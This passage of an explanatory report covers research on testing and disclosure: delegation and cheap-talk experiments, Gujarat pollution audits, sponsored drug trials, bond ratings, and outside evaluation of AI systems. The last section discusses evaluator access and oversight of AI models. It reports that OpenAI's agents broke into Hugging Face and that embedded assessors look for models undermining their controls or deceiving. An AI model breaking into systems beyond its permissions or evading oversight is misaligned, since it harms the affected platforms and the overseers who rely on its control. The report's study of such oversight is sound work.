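| Principal 35, agent 20 | 35 | 17.3 | 55 | 65.1 |

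Authority made agents search harder in every treatment, as the model predicts, but the effect was much larger than predicted. In the last row, authority raised the chance that agents bought by 48 percentage points, compared with a predicted 20.

Agents who had the right to choose paid too much for evidence. Even if the principal never saw anything, the cards were worth at most 30 points to the agent, and buying more than a 60 percent chance would cost him more than it gained. In three of the four treatments, agents bought more than a 60 percent chance on average.

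Many agents without the right to decide searched too little. Depending on the treatment, they bought no chance of seeing the cards in 28.5 to 50.3 percent of cases. Even an agent who thought the principal had a 90 percent chance of seeing the cards would gain 0.15 points from buying a 5 percent chance of seeing them himself, which cost 0.06. Confusion probably does not explain this, because the same people searched about as hard as everyone else when they had authority. Agents' average effort was low, but it was close to the most profitable level given that they expected principals to search hard. That average combines a large group who gave up with a smaller one who searched more than was worthwhile.

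Principals were also reluctant to give up the right to decide. They should have kept it when the agent's preferred option paid them 20 points and delegated when it paid them 35. They delegated 14 to 16 percent of the time in the first case, close to the prediction, but only 36 to 43 percent in the second. In the treatment where delegating should have helped most, principals who delegated earned 26.6 points on average and those who didn't earned 18.4.

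That comparison could mislead, because principals chose whether to delegate. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked them how hard they expected agents to search. When principals in this treatment kept the right to decide, their answers implied 92 percent of the time that they would earn more by giving it up and then searching sensibly. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated 56.5 percent of the time in the second half.

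### The price of keeping a decision

Fehr and colleagues think that principals dislike being overruled. Principals who delegated, saw the cards and then watched the agent take his favourite were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who got the same payoff without seeing the cards. In a survey after the 50-round version, principals rated the agent taking his favourite card 5.97 out of 7 if they had known nothing and 4.59 if they had known which card they wanted.

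Two further treatments tested this explanation directly. In one, a player without the decision right could neither search nor recommend a card, so the agent could not overrule a principal who delegated, and principals delegated 67 percent of the time. In the other, the predicted gain from delegating was similar but the agent could overrule them, and they delegated 41 percent of the time.

Fehr and colleagues attribute principals' dislike of being overruled to regret, since a principal who is overruled can see that she would have done better by keeping control. Participants who turned down more gambles in a separate task also delegated less. This fits the regret explanation, but people may also refuse gambles simply because they dislike losses.

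In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for separating the value of a decision right from the value of the outcomes it brings. If someone is indifferent between deciding for herself and letting another person decide in a way that would earn her 2 points more, she values the right itself at 2 points. They found that a large majority of participants placed some value on the right itself. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes later experiments in France and Japan that tested independence from others, power and self-reliance as possible motives. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive.

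A premium on control does not by itself change what a test is worth to an observer. If the test doesn't affect whether he has control, he gets the same premium with or without it. The premium does raise the value he places on control. In the release example with a prior of 0.3 and a test of quality 0.7, a premium of 0.1 would raise the value of control to the cautious observer from 0.32 to 0.42 once the test is going ahead.

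An observer's dislike of being overruled can lower the test's value to him, because he feels it only when he knows enough to object. Suppose he loses 0.1 whenever he has seen a result and the manager acts against his wishes. With a prior of 0.3, she releases the 58 percent of products that the test clears, although he would rather hold them, so the test's value to him falls from −0.32 to −0.38. With a prior of 0.2, they agree after either result, and the value stays at 1.02. He would therefore undervalue evidence only when he expects to disagree with the manager.

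The card game comes close to measuring what people will pay for evidence that someone else will act on, but it differs from the release example in two ways. The agent buys his information privately and can recommend whichever card suits him, while the observer's test is public. The agent also can't pay to keep the principal from learning something, so the game can't detect a negative value. An experiment could measure both positive and negative values by fixing the accuracy of a public test and asking participants for the most they would pay to have it run, or to stop it, when they control the decision and when they don't.

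### Senders who exaggerate less than they could

In experiments on reporting, the participant who has the evidence is usually called the sender and the one who decides the receiver. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that a biased sender who can lie without penalty will reveal only which of a few ranges contains the truth. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested this with a hidden state that could take five values. Senders revealed more about the state than the theory predicts even in its most informative case, and receivers relied on the messages more than predicted. Average payoffs for both were still very close to the predictions.

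Later experiments produced the same pattern. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of evidence supports the prediction that less information gets through as the two sides' interests diverge. It gives little or no support to the prediction that messages reveal only a range containing the true number. Senders instead seem to add something to the true number.

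In the earlier example about safeguards, if the decider knew that the observer always added his bias of 0.1, she could subtract it and learn the exact hazard. Her loss would fall from 0.031 to 0, unless he exaggerated more in response.

One explanation for why senders reveal more than theory predicts is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, the next exaggerates to a receiver he expects to believe him, and the next exaggerates more to a receiver he expects to discount what he says. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese participants also revealed more than predicted, and classified them by how many steps ahead they reasoned.

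A receiver can gain from a sender's restraint only if she discounts his message by the right amount, and receivers often believe too much. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) describes a 1999 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. Theory predicted no trade whether or not participants could talk, but they traded more when they could, partly because receivers were too credulous.

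### Receivers who trust silence

Unravelling should lead nearly every sender who can't fake evidence to disclose it. But Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

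A decider who makes this mistake can lose everything she would gain from the evidence. Take the release example with a prior of 0.2 and a test of quality 0.7, and suppose the salesman has results for 80 percent of products and hides every flag. A properly suspicious manager holds the products he says nothing about and gets a payoff of 0.30. A manager who treats his silence as uninformative releases everything and gets 0.20, the same as if nobody had tested anything.

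Because feedback matters, it is hard to predict how experienced deciders would behave. A buyer who soon discovers what a seller was hiding can learn to distrust silence, but a regulator may never find out what a silent company knew, in which case even a long career would not teach her to distrust it.

### Changing the sender's commitment

Fréchette and colleagues also ran an experiment with 384 students at New York University. The computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. The sender is therefore like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who wants a conviction whatever the facts are.

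Each round has three steps:

- The sender publicly announces a plan that gives the chance of each message for each colour.
- He learns the colour and can secretly change the plan.
- The receiver gets a message and guesses. The message comes from the announced plan with a known probability, which measures the sender's commitment, and otherwise from the changed plan.

Fréchette and colleagues set this probability at 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half of the treatments the sender could lie about the colour, and in the other half he could only name the true colour or send a neutral message. To measure how much information got through, they used the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess, which is 1 if she is always right and 0 if her guesses are unrelated to the colour. The theory predicts these correlations:

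| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender cannot lie | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Commitment should make a sender who can lie more believable, so more information gets through. When he can't lie, commitment lets him be vague. For example, if he knows whether a ball is red or blue, he can promise not to prove that it's red when it is. The receiver then can't conclude from a neutral message that the ball is blue.

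As predicted, more commitment led to more information when senders could lie and to less when they couldn't. The announced plans and the secret changes also differed as predicted. With 80 percent commitment, senders who could lie announced plans with an average informativeness of 0.43, then switched to messages with an informativeness of 0.02. Senders who couldn't lie announced plans at 0.83 and switched to messages at 0.99. These figures are for a hypothetical receiver who updates correctly. Many of the real receivers did not, but they paid more attention to the announced plan when it was more likely to produce the message.

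The main surprise was that, under full commitment, senders conveyed more information when they couldn't lie. In theory, the ability to lie should make no difference there. A dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would lead senders who could lie to reveal more than predicted, and they revealed less. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders are "commitment blind", meaning they announce the plan they would use if they had no commitment.

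Commitment blindness costs the sender money. Under full commitment, his best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. The receiver then guesses red two times in three, and the sender earns an average of $1.33 a round. A commitment-blind sender who can lie always says "red", so a rational receiver ignores him and guesses blue, and the sender earns nothing. If he can't lie, he proves that every red ball is red and earns an average of $0.67 a round.

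The receiver benefits from the sender's commitment blindness only when he can't lie. She earns $1.33 a round by always guessing blue, and she would do no better against the sender's best plan. Against a commitment-blind sender who can't lie, she is right every time and earns $2. A ban on false statements could therefore be worth up to $0.67 a round to her, although in theory it is worth nothing to her here. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that commitment blindness accounts for a considerable part of the gap they observed. The experiment was published as Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022).

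Senders may struggle partly because they have to design a plan from scratch. Fréchette and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Nguyen in which senders picked from a small set of ready-made plans, and a large fraction chose well given how receivers behaved. A drug company can hire specialists to design its trials, so it may have less trouble with design than a student in an experiment. It also has more reason to protect its credibility, because it deals with the same regulator for years, and more reason to mislead, because it has far more than $2 at stake in each decision. Experiments with anonymous partners and small payments can't show which of these pressures is stronger.

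## What audits, inspections and sponsored trials show

Field studies observe testers with real clients and real stakes but, unlike in laboratory experiments, researchers usually don't know the true quality of what was tested, so they can't tell whether a favourable report is accurate. An experiment with pollution audits in India solved this problem by measuring the pollution twice.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

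In Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory is therefore the observer, and the regulator, which sets any penalty, is the decider.

The Gujarat High Court set up this audit system in 1996 with several safeguards, including a limit of three consecutive years on an audit firm's work for the same plant and a power for the regulator to withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which for most of them was less than taking and analysing the samples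 cost. Some auditors probably took no measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
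- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

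Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings, taken at the same plants soon afterwards.

For particles in the air, auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, while the colleges found that 41 percent were. The auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report. Even if every plant that met the limit received one, only 44 percent of the plants with clean reports would have met the limit, compared with 41 percent of all plants.

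The new system removed most of the false reports. These are the results for all the pollutants together:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The difference fell by 23.4 percentage points, or 81 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system. More honest auditors signing up for the new system would therefore not fully explain the fall.

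The experiment shows that the four changes together made auditors more truthful. It can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid them, because every plant in the new system got all four changes. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, relative to the others, when the bonus began. But something else might have changed at the same time.

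The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could go on inventing readings and either keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few very high readings at plants under the old system contribute to this estimate. If the researchers cap the most extreme values, the estimated reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings are genuine, because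 the same plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Average pollution fell with little change in compliance because the reductions came mainly from the most polluting fifth of plants, many of which cut their emissions but were still over the limit.

The regulator's penalties offer an explanation. According to its records, when its own inspectors found a violation with a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 40 percent of cases when the reading was between two and five times the limit, and in more than 70 percent when the reading was above ten times the limit. The regulator therefore usually made these threats only when readings were well above the legal limit.

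Suppose a severe penalty costs a plant 100 and cleaning up costs 20. A plant at twelve times the limit has a 70 percent chance of a severe penalty if the regulator learns the truth, and a plant just over the limit has a 10 percent chance. These are their expected penalties:

| Plant | Auditor tells the truth 20% of the time | Auditor tells the truth 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve times the limit | 14 | 63 |
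| Just over the limit | 2 | 9 |

Better audits give the first plant a reason to clean up. The second plant is still better off paying the occasional penalty, even though its auditor has become just as honest.

This is an example of the rule that a result has value only if it changes an action. But the manager's test didn't change whether the product was dangerous, whereas a plant can reduce its pollution before the auditor arrives, so much of an audit's benefit may come before the regulator does anything. The plant still has no reason to clean up unless it expects the regulator to respond to what the auditor finds. Duflo and colleagues infer from the match between the penalties and the reductions that plants reasoned this way.

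They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They describe these figures as far from definitive, because the estimates rely on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and include only part of the cost of reducing it.

### More inspections, chosen at random

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment by the same researchers with the same regulator, in which they increased the number of official inspections. One might expect more visits to reduce pollution, because the inspectors don't depend on the plant for their fees. The regulator has too few staff to inspect plants often enough, according to Microeconomic Insights' account for general readers, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*.

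The experiment doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator normally decides which plants to visit, but it had to spread the extra inspections randomly across this group. Teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist from the regulator carried out these extra inspections, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised studies of social policy. Compliance increased only slightly.

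The researchers' explanation is that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose for itself. Given the pattern of penalties, most of the violations found on the extra visits were unlikely to lead to severe action. For example, suppose one plant in ten is an extreme violator, and the regulator imposes severe penalties only on those plants. A hundred random inspections would then lead to about 10 severe penalties. If the regulator knew enough to pick a group of plants in which three in ten were extreme violators, a hundred inspections would lead to about 30.

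The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator picks plants to inspect. This let them separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In a simulation, an inspection that the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This result depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment.

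Random assignment improved the audits because plants had been choosing their own auditors to avoid detection. But it weakened the inspections, because the regulator had been using its discretion over which plants to inspect to find the worst polluters.

The regulator still had poor information about which plants were dirty, and the inspection study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Truthful audits could supply some of that information. An honest report that one plant's reading was twelve times the limit is more useful to this regulator than several visits to plants just over the limit.

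### The same drugs under different sponsors

Drug companies fund an estimated 70 percent of clinical trials, and many studies have found that company-funded trials give more favourable results. That difference alone doesn't show that funding affects results, because a company may fund trials only of drugs it has good reason to think are effective, or it may compare its drug with a weak competitor. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) finds that companies do both.

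She avoids these problems by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three similar trials with other funding.

Her main sample has 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In all of them, neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which drug. She counts a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of the authors. She measures how much better the drug did than a placebo or, if the comparison had no placebo, than the least effective treatment.

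| Outcome | Average | Increase when the drug's maker is the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the comparison treatment | 0.35 standard deviations | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Drug is significantly better than the alternatives | 24% | 10 points |
| Drug is the most effective in its trial | 39% | 28 points |

The effect of sponsorship is about half the size of the average advantage, but it is larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, when all the trials being compared have industry funding. In some of those trials one company has an interest in the result, and in others its rival does. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates also have opposing interests, but both search for evidence on the same case, while a doctor may read only one side's trial.

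Most of the effect seems to arise after the trials have finished. A trial is more likely to be published when the sponsored drug does well, and this relationship is much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Selective publication can produce a large bias even if every trial is run honestly. The groups in these trials had 100 patients on average. With two groups of that size, the measured difference in response rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A company that ran four such trials and published only the best one would overstate its drug's advantage by about 7 points on average.

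Oostrom tries to estimate how much of the effect of sponsorship comes from missing trials. She found 163 antidepressant trials entered in a public registry between 2006 and 2010, and only 23 percent of them had results in her data. This suggests that about four trials take place for each one whose results readers can see. When she adds the unpublished trials she could find, the effect falls by 20 percent. If she assumes that three trials are missing for each one in her data, and that they resemble the unpublished ones she found, it falls by about 90 percent. The second figure is very uncertain because nobody knows the results of the missing trials.

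She finds little sign that sponsors design trials to favour their own drugs. Differences in dose, trial length, patients' age, severity of illness and other recorded features would account for only about 4 percent of the effect, though the margin of error runs up to 45 percent. Sponsors could also have influenced features she can't observe, such as how closely staff monitored patients. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, and companies tend to test their drugs earlier than other researchers do. When she allows for the time since a drug's approval, the effect falls from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations.

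Readers can treat missing results as bad news only if they know which trials took place. Leading medical journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005. The sponsorship effect is smaller after that date, and also smaller among registered trials, though the evidence for that is weaker. Registration may not be the only cause of the decline, because a 2007 American law also required companies to report results, and attitudes towards openness were changing.

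How much harm the bias does depends on how doctors and regulators use the results. If they already discount sponsored trials by the right amount, a change of funder would not affect which drugs they approve or prescribe. Oostrom roughly estimates that if they instead take sponsored results at face value, discounting them properly would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by 10 percent and prescriptions by 8 to 18 percent.

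### Bond ratings after the issuer began to pay

A credit rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) note that Moody's had made the same change in 1970. Between those years, a bond could have an S&P rating that investors had paid for and a Moody's rating that the issuer had paid for.

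*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower credit quality.

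Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out that bonds became safer in 1974, since Moody's ratings would then have risen too. It doesn't rule out other changes at S&P in the same period, such as a new method of assessing risk. But such a change would not easily explain why only some bonds got higher ratings, unless it mainly affected those bonds.

The comparison alone also can't show which ratings were more accurate. Issuers want high ratings, but investors have their own interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of a later study, reports that participants who rated companies on behalf of investors were biased by the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low, in which case the later ones could have been more accurate.

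Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give more reason to suspect that issuers influence ratings. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the staff who dealt with the business side. The difference between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that the staff on the business side had been too generous.

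### What a second measurement adds

A sponsor can influence evidence through the cases it selects, the test it runs and the results it reports. The drug and bond studies separate these three influences only partly. Comparing the same drugs or the same bonds removes the effect of the sponsor's choice of cases. Oostrom also observes some features of each trial's design and some of the results that companies left unpublished. But another trial of the same drugs may have different patients, and Moody's ratings are only another agency's opinion.

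In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, with the same methods, so the researchers could study false reporting directly. With the auditors' reports alone, they would have underestimated how much the reform reduced it. Auditors under the new system reported pollution 0.10 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old one, but actual pollution was falling at the same time, which lowered their readings. Relative to the colleges' readings, the reform raised reported pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

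The Gujarat results are stronger causal evidence than the others, but it is less clear how well they apply elsewhere. A Gujarat audit costs hundreds of dollars, while a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. A large testing firm with a valuable reputation might have more to lose from a false report. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but note that recent American experience with large auditors and rating agencies gives little support for relying on reputation alone. Their experiment also lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

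## What outside evaluators of AI systems can see and what their results change

The developer of an AI system usually decides which outsiders may test it, and then whether to release it. The outside evaluator is therefore the observer, and the developer is the decider. In Gujarat, by contrast, the decider was a regulator that could penalise a plant.

The evaluators discussed most below are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers.

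### Who controls the decision

None of these evaluators can stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's agreements with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are voluntary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims, which leaves the decision with OpenAI.

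The European Commission can both gather evidence about AI models and act on it. Since August 2026, it has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. It can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a provider that refuses. Because the Commission can disregard a weak result, it can't expect to be worse off for running a test unless the test changes how developers behave. But the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so the developer still chooses the default action.

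Laws that require audits fall between these two arrangements. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires them from 2028. An audit law can impose a fine, a deadline for repairs or a ban on release after a bad report, or it can require only the report, which leaves the developer in full control.

Other laws deal with who may do the testing. CNBC (2026) reports that California's governor signed two bills in September, one setting up a framework for "independent verification organizations" and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed a model in which the government would license such organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, includes a similar provision. A licence can stop a developer from choosing an unqualified evaluator, but it doesn't by itself give the evaluator any say over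 a release.

### How much evaluators can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate an evaluator's access to the model from the information the developer provides and the time allowed. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
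|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Full view of those workings, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

Giving outside evaluators more access to an AI system would arguably reduce both misses and false alarms, because they could use more methods and repeat tests that went wrong. It would also give them more opportunity to leak trade secrets, and it would take up the developer's staff time.

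Outside evaluators have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although some evaluations of other models have lasted more than 20 working days.

The timing of access matters as well as its length. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, as well as release candidates. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such a test comes too late to catch harm the model does during the developer's internal use, and it can't show whether the developer's staff monitor the model properly. Apollo Research has an interest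 in this argument because it wants evaluators to work inside the companies, but the point about timing is valid regardless of that interest.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could query the final model and a version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as the lowest level of access to the model, because METR couldn't examine the model's internal workings. The UK institute has also tested OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI disclosed in August 2026.

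In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a four-level scale to rate how much confidence an audit can justify. They place the best current practice at level one. At level two, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. At level four, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that levels three and four aren't feasible yet. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they might benefit from demand for such audits. They are also well placed to know what evaluators can't currently see.

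### Who pays and who approves the report

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The British government funds the UK institute.

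Anthropic has a different arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly to test its safeguards and models. Anthropic said in its announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

An evaluator that refuses payment still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models, so it has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason because the plants they audited chose them. But losing access to models would harm a nonprofit with other donors less than a firm that depends on fees.

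Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. Brundage and colleagues note that access to non-public information usually comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR disclosed the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

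For a broader report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) causing harm inside the companies. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

Three later arrangements with OpenAI have different terms. In one, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research describes another in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, describes the third in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

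| Evaluator | Length | Limits on the public report | Can the evaluator reveal how the limits affected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | 3 weeks | Broad summary only, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information | They couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research | 4 months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Yes |
| Transluce | 6 weeks | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

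The last column matters because readers can learn from silence only if they know there is something to disclose, as with the seller's tested item. If Apollo Research reports that OpenAI withheld some evidence, readers learn that the evidence exists. But the gap isn't a clear sign of bad news, because OpenAI may be protecting a trade secret. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to limit this ambiguity. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it might be unfavourable.

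Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can learn things from the test that the public can't, including results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The pledges of September 2026

Interest in outside evaluation rose sharply after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood examine its records of the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered worse than human researchers'.

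In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 29 September, President Trump presented an accord with leading technology companies that encouraged each of them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Under it, each company is also responsible for developing its own technology safely, so the companies kept control.

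At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

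OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it still intended to bring in outside assessors.

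Neither side has published enough detail to settle the dispute. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals can affect evaluations, because employees who are unsure what they are allowed to tell evaluators may avoid speaking to them at all. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to talk. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and it doesn't show how many people felt this way.

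OpenAI announced its first group of inside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

A team of six from Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them in training, in tests and in internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, are good enough. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

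The terms fall short of what Altman promised, at least so far. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may speak to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages.

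OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had set out a broader plan, which includes analysing a developer's internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that the work it had agreed with METR was narrower.

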